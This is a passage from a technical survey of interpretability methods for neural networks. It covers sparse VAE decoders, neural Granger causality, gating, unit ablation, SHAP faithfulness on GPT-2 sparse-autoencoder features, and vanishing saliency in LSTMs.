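Here z is the latent vector. If column j of W_g contains only zeros, unit j cannot affect group g. Training maximises

E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) + log p(θ) − λ Σ_(g,j) ‖w_(g,j)‖

The first two terms are the reconstruction term and the penalty of an ordinary VAE, where q is the distribution the encoder outputs. The last term is a group lasso penalty, which adds up the lengths of all the columns w_(g,j) and multiplies the sum by a strength λ.

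After each gradient step, the algorithm shortens every column of W_g by a fixed amount, the learning rate times λ, and sets any column shorter than that to zero. If the amount is 0.1, the column (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, becomes (0.24, 0.32), while (0.03, 0.04) becomes (0, 0). The remaining term, log p(θ), penalizes large weights elsewhere in the decoder. Without it, training could make the penalty on W_g negligible by shrinking W_g and scaling its output back up in the next layer.

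Ainsworth and colleagues first tested the method on 8 × 8 images in which one random row was shaded. With eight units and each row treated as a group, every unit came to control exactly one row. With 16 units, the unneeded ones lost their connections.

They then trained the model on recordings of one person walking, with 59 angles grouped into 29 joints. In the 16-unit model, the three joints most strongly linked to one unit were the left foot, left lower leg and left upper leg. Other units' top three joints, such as left hand, left thumb and upper back, were harder to explain anatomically. Three units shared the top three of thorax, upper back and lower back, and two shared head, upper neck and lower neck, so these units can't be distinguished by their top three joints alone.

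The order within each list is also less reliable than the zeros. A column of zeros rules out any effect, but Ainsworth and colleagues ranked joints by the length of the column, and the rest of a joint's decoder can amplify a short column or dampen a long one.

The penalty had little cost in accuracy. The table gives log-likelihoods on a new walk for models with 16 units, where higher is better:

| Training walks | Ordinary VAE | oi-VAE |
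|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,518 | −3,550 |
| 2 | −251 | −188 |
| 5 | 18 | 31 |
| 10 | 114 | 108 |

Ainsworth and colleagues argue that the penalty helps when training data are limited. As evidence, they cite a test on a brisk walk unlike the training data. The oi-VAE scored about −199,000 when trained on one walk, and the ordinary VAE scored about −724,000. Both fell to about −19.3 million when trained on ten walks, so neither generalised well to the faster walk. *Disentangled VAE Representations for Multi-Aspect and Missing Data* (2018) later divided the body into five larger groups and again found that each latent dimension interacted with only a few of them.

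### When the latent factors are identifiable

A sparse solution is more informative if no other solution fits the data equally well. In most VAEs, rotating the latent space and adjusting the decoder to match mixes the latent dimensions without changing the fit. *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (Moran, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions that rule this out.

Their sparse VAE has a mask for each feature instead of each group. The decoder computes feature j from w_j ⊙ z, which multiplies each latent value by the matching entry of the mask w_j. If the entry for unit k is zero, that unit cannot affect the feature. Training maximises

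Σ_i {E_q[log p(x_i | z_i, W)] − KL(q(z_i | x_i) ‖ p(z_i))} + E[log p(W | Γ) p(Γ | η) p(η)]

The final term is a spike-and-slab lasso prior. It treats each mask entry as coming either from a "spike" concentrated near zero or from a wider "slab". Γ records which, and η gives the share of features linked to each unit. If p is the current probability that an entry w belongs to the slab, the penalty per unit of |w| is

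p λ_1 + (1 − p) λ_0

with λ_0 much larger than λ_1. For λ_0 = 10, λ_1 = 1 and η = 0.5, this is about 9.2 at w = 0 but only 1.01 at w = 1. The prior therefore pushes small entries towards zero and barely shrinks large ones, whereas an ordinary lasso penalises both at the same rate.

The identifiability result allows the latent factors to be correlated but requires at least two "anchor features" for each one. These features depend on that factor alone and in the same way, as with two words that occur only in texts about one topic. Moran and colleagues prove that if the anchors are known and the data are unlimited, any two solutions that fit equally well have the same factors, apart from their order and a separate invertible rescaling of each one. They also prove that, under further assumptions, the covariance of the data reveals which features are anchors.

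Moran and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples of seven features, generated from two factors with a correlation of 0.6. They gave the model five latent units. The model removed three, and the other two matched the true factors. An ordinary VAE recovered only one factor well. This example does not meet the anchor condition, because no two features depend on a factor through the same function, so the method can succeed even where the theorem does not guarantee it. Moran and colleagues also report that the method predicted held-out text and film ratings better than related methods did.

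The separate masks require one pass through the decoder per feature at each training step, so the sepsis data, with 136 features, would need 136 passes instead of one. The masks are also the same for every sample, which suits genes or vital signs but not the pixels of an image.

### What the decoder generates and what the encoder reads

In both autoencoders, the sparse links run from units to reconstructed features, so they do not indicate which features the encoder used to calculate a unit's value. Suppose x_1 = z_1 and x_2 = z_1 + z_2. In the decoder, z_2 affects only x_2, but the encoder has to calculate x_2 − x_1 to recover z_2. A list of z_2's input features taken from the decoder would therefore omit x_1, even though raising x_1 by one lowers the encoder's estimate of z_2 by one.

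Neither Ainsworth and colleagues nor Moran and colleagues penalise the encoder in this way. Explaining why a unit is high for a particular patient would still require an attribution method for the encoder, such as the integrated Jacobian. The decoder's links are better suited to describing which measurements vary together.

### Selecting past series with neural Granger causality

One series Granger-causes another if its past helps to predict the other's future. This does not show that changing the first series would change the second. *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series* (Tank, Shojaie and colleagues, 2018) looks for Granger-causal links by penalising a network's input weights.

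They train a separate network g_i for each predicted series i. In the LSTM version, training minimises

Σ_t (x_(t,i) − g_i(past))² + λ Σ_j ‖W_j‖

where W_j contains all the weights from input series j to the network's gates and memory update. The selection rule is that series j drives series i if W_j is not zero. When W_j is zero, series j has no route into the hidden state at any time step, so the network cannot use it.

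A nonzero W_j does not prove that the network uses series j, because the series' effects through different hidden units can cancel out. Tank and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the penalty makes training favour zero weights over such cancellations, and their simulations support this. The method also selects inputs only for the network as a whole, so each hidden unit may still respond to all the selected series.

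A second version uses a feedforward network that receives the last K values of every series. Its hierarchical penalty,

λ Σ_j Σ_k ‖(W_j^k, …, W_j^K)‖

covers the weights W_j^k for series j at lag k. The weights for lag 3 appear in three of the norms and those for lag 1 in only one, so distant lags cost more. Training then removes the longest lags first and keeps each selected series up to some maximum lag.

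Tank and colleagues tested both versions on the Lorenz-96 equations, a simplified climate model whose true links are known. A larger forcing constant F makes the series more chaotic. They varied λ and calculated the AUC, in per cent, for ranking true links above false ones:

| Network | F = 10, 500 steps | F = 10, 1,000 steps | F = 40, 500 steps | F = 40, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 95.7 | 99.1 | 86.5 | 92.0 |
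| LSTM | 76.1 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 96.25 |

Both versions recovered the links well with enough data, but neither was consistently better. On five simulated gene-expression datasets with 100 series each, the LSTM version had a higher AUC than all the earlier methods it was compared with. In motion-capture data, it found links in both directions between the left and right knees. These links are plausible for exercises such as running in place, but they can't be checked because the true links in these recordings are unknown.

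*Granger Causality using Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a simpler model that applies the same learned function to every input value and then combines the results linearly. The model is easier to interpret, but it assumes that one function suits all inputs.

### Penalty strength and near-duplicate inputs

The selected features depend on λ. In a simulation by Tank and colleagues with ten series and true links up to lag 3, λ = 0.01 produced false links and lags that were too long. Raising λ to 0.037 gave almost perfect results, and stronger penalties weakened the longer lags. The AUC does not capture the difficulty of choosing λ, because it summarises the ranking over many values. A hospital would have to choose one value without knowing the true links.

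The maximum lag matters less with the hierarchical penalty than with an ordinary group penalty. When Tank and colleagues increased it from 5 to 20, the AUC stayed near 94 with the hierarchical penalty but fell from 89.2 to 84.2 with the group penalty. The autoencoders also require choosing the number of latent units. In Ainsworth and colleagues' four-unit model, one unit covered both the head and the fingers, while separate units covered them in the 16-unit model. Both kinds of autoencoder can drop surplus units, so choosing too many does less harm.

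Near-duplicate inputs make the selection ambiguous at any value of λ. Suppose two input series are identical and a hidden unit's weights on them must sum to 1. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same predictions and the same penalty, so the selection depends on the starting weights. If one series has slightly less noise, training may keep it and drop the other. A clinician could then wrongly conclude that the dropped measurement carries no information. Tank and colleagues do not test this case.

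Sparse decoders avoid this problem because they have to reconstruct every feature. If PM2.5 and PM10 rise and fall together, both can stay linked to the same unit. Ainsworth and colleagues intended to find such groups.

### Learned gates that select inputs at each time step

A penalty on input weights makes one selection for the whole dataset. A learned gate can make a new one at every time step. Lai, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, train an agent by reinforcement learning to choose a number u_t, either 0 or 1:

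h_t = RNN(u_t · x_t, h_(t−1))

If u_t = 0, the network receives zeros instead of all the readings at that step. The agent also chooses whether to connect an earlier hidden state directly to the current one, and which time steps count in training. The agent's reward depends on forecast error.

On road-traffic data, the mean squared error averaged 0.232 across several recurrent networks and forecast lengths, compared with 0.289 for the best competing method. Because the agent makes all three choices jointly, this comparison does not show how much the input selection helped. The gate also keeps or drops all 862 traffic sensors together, so it selects times but not features.

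Lai and colleagues say that the gate identifies informative time steps, but the forecast comparison does not test that claim. One reason to doubt it is that the agent receives x_t before it makes its choices, so a reading that the gate blocks can still influence which earlier hidden state the network connects to. The data are also scaled from −1 to 1, so the network receives the same input for a blocked reading as for one in the middle of the range. Changing the blocked readings and rerunning both the agent and the network would show whether those readings have any effect.

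*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) comes closer to a test. Its forecaster reads only the input that a mask lets through, and a budget limits how much that is. On data from electricity transformers, sparse masks lowered the squared error by 0.4% to 0.6% for one forecast length, but raised the absolute error by 3% to 6%. Without the budget, the fidelity score was a perfect 1.0, but the paper calls that score vacuous because the mask let everything through.

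*A Set-Sequence Model for Time Series* (2025) uses the pattern of the gates as evidence. For a subprime mortgage, a learned matrix gave most of the weight to other subprime mortgages in the same ZIP code. This pattern is plausible because it agrees with earlier research on mortgages, but that agreement does not establish that the forecasts depend on it.

In *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026) compared learned gates with the effect of removing features. Their network estimated four parameters of a brain model from seven features that summarised simulated recordings. A gate multiplied each feature by a number between 0 and 1. They scored each feature by multiplying its gate value by its absolute value, then removed each feature in turn, retrained the network and measured the loss of accuracy.

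The gَates' ranking of the features was negatively correlated with the ranking by how much removing each feature hurt predictions, with a rank correlation of −0.61 for independent gates and −0.56 for gates that had to sum to one. Removing total signal power lowered R², the share of variance explained, by 0.21, about five times as much as removing any other feature, but it ranked last or second to last by gate. This mismatch could not be detected from accuracy, since R² was 0.792 with independent gates and 0.791 without gates.

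One possible reason is that a large weight can offset a small gate. A gate of 0.2 followed by a weight of 5 has the same effect as a gate of 1 followed by a weight of 1. Ainsworth and colleagues had to prevent this in their decoder. Deshmukh and colleagues do not establish what the gates measured instead.

As with the retrained digit autoencoders, a network retrained without one feature may use the remaining inputs differently from the original, in this case by relying on a correlated feature instead. This could explain some of the disagreement over dominant frequency, which ranked first or second by the gates but sixth by retraining. It cannot explain the result for total signal power, because the other six features did not make up for its removal.

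## Tests that remove or change latent units

A removal test like the one that exposed Deshmukh and colleagues' misleading gates can also check a ranking of latent units.

### Representation erasure

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied this check to text models. To score a dimension d, they set it to zero, rerun the trained network and measure how much the loss on the correct label grows relative to its original size:

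I(d) = average over examples of (S without d − S) / S, where S = −log P(correct label)

The printed formula has the opposite sign, but the reported scores follow this version. A score of 2 means the loss tripled, and a negative score means the network does better without the dimension. The same formula works for input dimensions, hidden units and whole words.

Dividing by S makes the score depend on how confident the network was. If an erasure lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.90, the score is 9.5. If it lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.1, a much larger drop, the score is only 2.3.

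Li and colleagues trained small networks on 50-dimensional word vectors for tasks such as labelling parts of speech. With one set of vectors, GloVe, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained, dimension 26 became dominant. With both removed, importance spread over the other dimensions, and part-of-speech accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 91.2% with all 50. A network could therefore learn the task without dimension 31, although the original one depended on it. Dimensions 26 and 31 were both correlated with word frequency, and removing them clearly hurt only the prediction of word frequency itself.

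In higher layers, the scores were lower and more even, so removing any single unit there did little harm.

Li and colleagues also scored words by erasing them in three networks that rated the sentiment of film reviews. "Wonderful" scored 9.5 in a bidirectional LSTM, 3.3 in an ordinary LSTM and 0.7 in a plain recurrent network. They suggest that gates help LSTMs focus on such words. However, the LSTMs were also more accurate, and if they were also more confident, dividing by S would inflate their scores.

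To explain a whole decision, they look for the smallest set of words D whose removal changes the label:

minimise |D| such that label(text without D) ≠ label(text)

The smallest set of words whose deletion changes the label differs from a minimal sufficient subset, which preserves the prediction when kept alone. Trying every combination takes too long, so a second network learns by reinforcement learning whether to keep or delete each word. Its reward is 1/|D|, where |D| is the number of deleted words, if the label changes and zero otherwise. Changing the label with two deletions therefore earns 0.5, while doing so with five earns 0.2. A penalty for switching between keeping and deleting within a sentence favours keeping or deleting whole phrases.

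Li and colleagues tried this search on hotel reviews, with models that predicted separate ratings from 1 to 5 for service, location, rooms and value. For a memory network, which uses attention over words and sentences, the search mostly deleted phrases about the relevant aspect. For a bidirectional LSTM, it deleted more words, sometimes about other aspects. They concluded from this that the memory network was probably the better model. The LSTM predicted the room rating correctly for only 29.8% of reviews, so the deletions that look irrelevant may accurately show which words a poor model used. The search is also approximate and may have missed smaller sets of words.

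### Ranking LSTM cells by their response to simple signals

In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) rank cells without running the full network on real data. They isolate each cell with its own input and recurrent weights, then feed it either a signal that jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through or a sine wave. They record how far the output moves, how quickly it settles and how widely it swings. They expect cells with large responses to matter most.

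Researchers removed cells one at a time from networks with 128 cells. In networks that forecast carbon dioxide levels or classified digits read pixel by pixel, removing cells with large responses harmed performance more than removing other cells. In a network that classified protein structure, the error was about the same whichever cell they removed.

Hasani and colleagues count the protein result as a success because they judged the cells' responses to be roughly equal, but their own measurements suggest the responses varied. The sine amplitudes were 0.68 ± 0.22 in the protein network and 0.27 ± 0.04 in the carbon dioxide network, so the protein cells differed more in amplitude but mattered equally. The strength of the other matches is hard to judge because the paper shows the trends as smoothed curves without correlation coefficients. Isolating a cell also ignores its connections to the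 rest of the network. A cell whose output varies widely has little effect if the weights applied to that output are small.

### Readable units and important units

A unit with an obvious meaning need not be important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selectively each unit in an image classifier responds to one class:

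selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. The researchers then removed units and measured the increase in test loss. The rank correlation between selectivity and this increase was only 0.095 for a digit classifier. It was −0.428 for a classifier of small photographs, where removing more selective units tended to increase the loss less. None of these networks was recurrent.

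Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance is the wrong output to measure. In a network that recognises 365 kinds of places, they removed a unit that responds to beds. Accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms, but overall accuracy, which averages over all 365 classes, fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%.

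Even for single classes, a unit's selectivity is a limited guide to its importance. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation with a magnitude of only about 0.22 between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy that removing it causes for any class. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

Removing units from a trained network also can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training. The networks did not need to learn selectivity, and in some cases selectivity made them worse.

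### Why a ranking and a removal test can disagree

If removing a top-ranked unit has no effect, the ranking may be unfaithful. The unit may rank highly only because it is correlated with units the network uses, which can happen when units are ranked by KS distance.

Redundancy can produce the same result even when the ranking is faithful. Suppose the output is the larger of two units, both equal to 1. With a baseline of zero, each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0, so removing units in groups can reveal effects that single removals miss. Redundancy seems to have mattered in a study by Amjad and colleagues, cited in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020). When they removed single units, their results agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues, but when they removed units cumulatively, selectivity appeared beneficial.

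An intervention can also put the network in a state that never occurs on real inputs. Suppose two units, u and v, are always equal on real inputs, and the output is u + 10(u − v). When both are 3, the output is 3. Setting v to zero raises the output to 33, although the second term is zero on every real input. The size of that effect is therefore weak evidence of how the network normally behaves.

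The choice of replacement value matters for the same reason. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their mean did more damage than setting them to zero, possibly because many of the units were often off. A unit that is 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest has a mean of 1, a value it never takes. Using the unit's value from another real input avoids this, though its combination with the other units' values may still be unusual.

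### A direction shared by many units

In recurrent networks, the important quantity may be spread over the whole hidden state. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues examined an LSTM that classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Its individual units seemed impossible to interpret, but two or three principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most, captured about 90% of the variance.

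They then searched for fixed points, which are states that barely change when the input is zero. They found about 500, spread along a curve whose main direction matched the weights that turn the hidden state into a prediction. Positive words pushed the state towards one end of the curve and negative words towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. The state's position along the curve therefore works as a running count of positive and negative words.

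To see how long the count lasts, they approximated the update near a fixed point h* by a linear one:

h_t − h* ≈ J (h_(t−1) − h*) + K x_t

J contains the derivatives of the new state with respect to the previous state, and K contains those with respect to the input. Each step multiplies a deviation from the fixed point along an eigenvector of J by the corresponding eigenvalue λ, which gives a time constant of 1/|ln |λ|| words. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two about 100. By the end of an average Yelp review, which has about 175 words, the first word would keep e^(−0.175), or 84%, of its effect along the slowest direction and 17% along the next two.

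The linear approximation has an error of around 10% at each step. The errors accumulate, and over whole reviews it classified much less accurately than the LSTM. Word counts also don't fully explain the LSTM's accuracy, which was 95.05% on Yelp, compared with 93.37% for a classifier based only on word counts. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect that an unidentified mechanism handles phrases such as "not bad". They found similar dynamics in nearly all the combinations of four network types and three datasets that they tried.

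A ranking of single units would miss this mechanism. If 100 units contributed equally to the count, removing one would change it by 1%, and the units would rank almost equally. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not remove units, but the shared direction explains why removing units one at a time could reveal no important unit, even in a network that uses a simple method.

Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, rank units by the information they hold as a group:

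I_R = H(X_in; X_out; Y_R | Y_0)

One measure of a group of units Y_R is the information that it shares with both the input and the output and that the remaining units Y_0 do not contain. The algorithm starts with every unit in Y_R and repeatedly moves to Y_0 the unit whose removal reduces this information least.

The method was tested on plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with 12 units. In one task the networks had to remember three binary values, and in the other the size, direction and brightness of a moving block. Zeroing the units selected for one property reduced accuracy on that property more than on the other two. Each property was spread over several units, and single units often held information about more than one property.

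The information could also move between units over time. In GRUs and LSTMs, it settled in the same units within about three steps. In plain recurrent networks trained to answer after a fixed delay, it kept moving, so a ranking of units made at one time step might be wrong at the next. It moved less when Hintze and colleagues varied the delay during training. These are very small networks on artificial tasks, but they show that researchers running a removal test have to specify when they remove a unit.

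### SHAP on sparse-autoencoder units

Chen and colleagues used SHAP to rank units in their medical models but did not check the ranking by intervention. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) ran such a check on a language model in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*.

The units came from a sparse autoencoder, which writes an internal vector z as a weighted sum of learned directions d_i:

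z ≈ b + Σ_i a_i d_i

The vector b is a constant, and most of the a_i are zero for any given text. Each a_i is a latent unit, which the literature calls a feature. Researchers hope these units have clearer meanings than the original dimensions of z, each of which may help represent many things.

The language model was GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, and the autoencoder represented its seventh layer with 32,768 units. Xie and Al-Moubayed ran film-review sentences through the model and recorded the units at the last token. GPT-2 does not output a sentiment label, so they trained two classifiers, or probes, on the recorded units. In the linear arm of the study, the probe was a logistic regression on all 32,768 units and had 76.1% accuracy. In the MLP (multilayer perceptron) arm, the probe was a network with one hidden layer and had 73.5% accuracy. The MLP probe received only the 116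 units that had a nonzero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of validation sentences. The main comparison in both arms covers these 116 units.

They steered GPT-2 by increasing one unit at the last token by an amount scaled to its usual activation. They decoded the result back into layer 7 and let the rest of GPT-2 run. They then measured how much this changed GPT-2's score for "wonderful" minus its score for "awful" as the next word. As a control, they encoded and decoded the vector without changing any unit, to separate the effect of steering from the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

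The table gives rank correlations between each method's scores and the effects of steering. Importance compares absolute sizes, and direction compares signed values:

| Arm | Method | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| MLP | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| MLP | Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| MLP | Gradient times change from baseline | 0.197 | −0.031 |
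| MLP | Size of probe weights | −0.011 | not applicable |

After correction for the number of tests, only the correlations of 0.256, 0.279, 0.278 and 0.410 remained significant. SHAP therefore gave a weak indication of which units matter and no indication of the direction of their effects. In the MLP arm, the three attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than with the effects of steering. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is faithful.

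In a repeat with ten random samples of 20 units, no result was significant after correction. The small sample size is probably the reason, because the average correlations in the linear arm were similar to those in the table (0.264 for SHAP's importance and 0.320 for the direction of the probe weights).

The result for direction has a simpler explanation than a failure of SHAP. In the linear arm, SHAP again multiplies a unit's weight by its distance from the average, here over 100 background sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these signed values over 2,000 other sentences:

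average SHAP value = w_j · (mean of a_j in the test sentences − mean of a_j in the background)

The test and background sets are random samples from the same dataset, so their means differ only by chance. Suppose a unit has a weight of 2 and averages 0.48 in the test sentences. Its score is −0.04 if the background average is 0.50 and +0.04 if it is 0.46, even though the unit pushes the probe towards "positive" in both cases. The probe weights keep their signs, which may be why they did so much better. Exact Shapley values in the MLP arm would cancel in the same way, because swapping a sentence with its reference reverses every score.

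SHAP values for single sentences do not have this problem. When Xie and Al-Moubayed removed active units from 100 sentences, these values correlated positively but weakly with the direction of the effect (0.144 in the linear arm and 0.094 in the MLP arm). They seemed much better than the averages at ranking importance only when the test included inactive units. Removing a unit that is already zero does nothing, so a method can score well on that test just by identifying which units are active.

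Another reason for the mismatch is that the attributions explain the probe's output, whereas the steering test measures changes in GPT-2's output. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to test whether the scores also apply to the language model. But SHAP could describe the probe perfectly and still fail the steering test if GPT-2 doesn't use the same units to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". Measuring how steering changes the probe's output as well would separate errors in SHAP's description of the probe from differences between the probe and GPT-2. The study also covers only one model, layer, autoencoder and task.

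In a final test, they edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. When they added a clause such as "it was wonderful", attribution ranked the units that changed above those that did not with an AUC of 0.792. The AUC was only 0.520, close to chance, when they deleted a sentiment word. They conclude that these methods detect the presence of an influence better than its absence. The position of the edit may also have contributed, because the sentiment word in an added clause always came just before the end of the sentence, next to the token whose units they scored, while a deleted word could come from anywhere.

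## Recurrent-network saliency tested where the important inputs are known

Researchers rarely know which inputs a model used on real recordings, so they also test attribution methods on artificial sequences in which they place the informative features. By moving these features earlier or later, they can check whether a method finds them equally well at every time step. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) ran this test on LSTMs in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* and found that gradient saliency was biased towards the last few time steps.

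### Why the gradient fades

An early input reaches the final output of a recurrent network only through the hidden states in between, so the chain rule gives its gradient as a product:

∂S/∂x_t = (∂S/∂h_T) · (∂h_T/∂h_(T−1)) ⋯ (∂h_(t+1)/∂h_t) · (∂h_t/∂x_t)

Here S is the score of the predicted class and T is the last time step. If each state-to-state derivative multiplies the gradient's size by 0.8, about 11% of the gradient remains after 10 steps and about 1% after 20.

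For an LSTM, Ismail and colleagues approximate each of these derivatives as

∂h_t/∂h_(t−1) ≈ o_t · (1 − tanh²(c_t)) · f_t

where c_t is the memory vector, o_t the output gate and f_t the forget gate. They conclude that the forget gate controls how much saliency survives. That is right, but the formula exaggerates the loss. Memory passes directly from one step to the next, and on that route only f_t multiplies the gradient each time. The other two factors apply once, when the final memory produces the output. If f_t is 0.99 and the other two multiply to 0.8, the approximation leaves 0.9% after 20 steps, while the direct route leaves 82%.

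How much an input's effect fades therefore depends on what the network has learned. In the sentiment LSTM that Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed, the direction that decays most slowly would keep 98% of an input's effect after 20 words.

### A shorter path for the gradient

Input-cell attention, the remedy in the 2019 paper, changes what the LSTM receives. At each step the network reads a weighted average of all the inputs so far, instead of only the current one:

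A_t = softmax(W_2 tanh(W_1 X_tᵀ)), M_t = A_t X_t

The rows of X_t are the inputs up to time t. Each row of A_t contains one weight per time step, and these weights sum to 1. M_t therefore contains several weighted averages of the inputs. Ismail and colleagues averaged these into a single vector for their experiments.

An early input now enters the last update directly, so its gradient has a route that skips the intermediate states. With equal weights over 100 steps, every input, including the first, would have a weight of 0.01 in the last update. In the example with a factor of 0.8, the first input's gradient would shrink to less than a billionth of its size over the same 100 steps.

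This changes the model as well as the saliency map. Someone who wants to explain an existing LSTM would have to train a new network, and the map would describe that network instead of the original.

### Planted boxes at different times

Each artificial sample had 100 features over 100 time steps, filled with random noise of mean 0 and variance 1. In a box covering certain features and times, Ismail and colleagues added 1 to every value for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They scored each saliency map R by its weighted Jaccard similarity to the sample:

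J = Σ min(|x_i|, R_i) / Σ max(|x_i|, R_i)

The table gives this score, with the network's accuracy in brackets:

| Network | Box at steps 0–30 | Box at steps 30–70 | Box at steps 70–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000 (53.4%) | 0.000 (98.6%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.000 (50.7%) | 0.000 (53.2%) | 0.013 (100%) |
| LSTM with self-attention | 0.048 (100%) | 0.048 (100%) | 0.045 (100%) |
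| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 (100%) | 0.124 (100%) | 0.110 (100%) |

Self-attention averages the hidden states, while input-cell attention averages the inputs. Both gave similar scores at all three box positions, but the plain LSTM scored above zero only for the late box. When the LSTM read handwritten digits row by row, its saliency also faded for the early rows.

Even an accurate saliency map can get a low score, because the formula compares saliency with the data, and the noise outside the box has an average absolute value of 0.8. If the box filled 15% of the grid, a map with 1 in every planted cell and 0 elsewhere would score only about 0.13. The score also depends on the scale of the map, so if all the gradients are small, it will be near zero no matter where the largest ones are.

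Fading can't explain all the low scores either. Another version of the LSTM based its output on each unit's highest value over time, which gives early states a direct route to the prediction. This network classified 99.9% of the early-box samples correctly, yet its saliency scored 0.002. Input-cell attention didn't always help. Adding it to the self-attention network lowered the score for the middle box from 0.048 to 0.014.

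### Missed inputs and forgotten inputs

A small gradient for an early input can mean that the model has stopped using that input, or that it uses the input in a way the gradient does not capture. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out more generally that one cannot tell from a single explanation whether the method failed or correctly described a flawed model.

Two one-unit networks show the difference. In the first, h_t = 0.8 h_(t−1) + x_t. Raising an input by 1 changes the state 20 steps later by about 0.01, so the small gradient is accurate. The second is h_t = tanh(5 h_(t−1) + x_t), starting at zero. If the first input is 1 and the rest are 0, the state climbs to almost 1 and stays there, and if the first input is −1 instead, the state stays near −1. The first input determines the final state, but its gradient is almost zero because tanh is nearly flat at both ends.

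Integrated gradients would in principle give that input full credit, but almost all of the change happens extremely close to the baseline of zero, so a sum over 300 points could easily miss it. A completeness check would reveal the error.

A control that replaces the early inputs to the same trained model with other realistic values, then checks whether the predictions change, separates the two cases. Replacing these inputs together helps keep redundancy between neighbouring inputs from hiding their effect.

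Accuracy provides a weaker version of this check when nothing outside the box is informative. The plain LSTM was near chance on the early box, so it had not learned the task and there was little for a saliency method to detect. On the middle box it reached 98.6%, so it must have used some of the planted values, though not necessarily many. The best possible classifier reading n cells from the box has accuracy Φ(√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Five cells are enough for 98.7%, and all five could come from one time step.

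The bidirectional LSTM's failure on the early box is odd, since its backward half reads that box last. It may have failed because the classifier used the state at the final time step, where the backward half has read only one input.

Ismail and colleagues came closer to the full control with brain scans from the Human Connectome Project. The networks were trained to use the activity of 360 brain regions to classify whether a person was gambling or doing a memory task. Each sample had 38 time steps of the task followed by 10 of rest. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so that period contained no useful information.

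More than 70% of the plain LSTM's top-ranked inputs came from the rest period, which made up only 21% of the sample. Removing the top 10% of inputs by the plain LSTM's own ranking lowered its accuracy by 2%, while removing the inputs that the input-cell attention network ranked highest lowered it by 6%. The plain LSTM therefore relied on inputs that its saliency map ranked too low. The high scores during rest may still be accurate, since a model can be sensitive to noise that doesn't help it.

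### Important times and important features

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) extended the test to 70 artificial datasets with 50 features and 50 time steps. Each paired one of ten arrangements of the planted values with one of seven kinds of background, such as random noise, waves and series that resemble their own recent past. In some arrangements, the planted values filled a large, small or moving box. In others, only a few features or a short time window carried information, or the class depended on where the planted values were instead of their sign.

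They trained LSTMs with and without input-cell attention, transformers, and temporal convolutional networks (TCNs), which apply learned filters along the time axis. They reported results only for models with more than 95% accuracy, which excludes cases like the early box. They compared ten attribution methods, including gradients, integrated gradients, several SHAP methods, and methods that replace or shuffle inputs, with a random ranking as a control.

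To compare methods, Ismail and colleagues selected the top-ranked inputs that together held a given share of the total saliency. Precision was the share of the selected saliency that fell on planted inputs. Recall was the share of the planted inputs' total saliency that the selection captured. They also measured how much accuracy fell when they replaced the selected inputs with fresh background values, which kept the altered samples close to the training data.

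The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of attribution method did. For LSTMs, masking the top-ranked inputs reduced accuracy about as much as masking random ones. A steep fall in accuracy after masking was also a poor sign of a good explanation, because the methods with the steepest falls usually had the lowest precision and recall.

Most methods identified the informative time steps but not which features were informative at those steps. For example, if five of the 50 features are informative at a time step and a method gives all 50 the same high score, recall for that step is perfect but precision is only 0.1. Many saliency maps showed this pattern. The maps became much clearer when the researchers gave the same data to an image network, or rearranged the values into a single long series for a TCN. They do not establish the mathematical reason.

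### Temporal saliency rescaling

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), scores times and features separately. It works on top of any attribution method:

1. Compute the ordinary saliency map.
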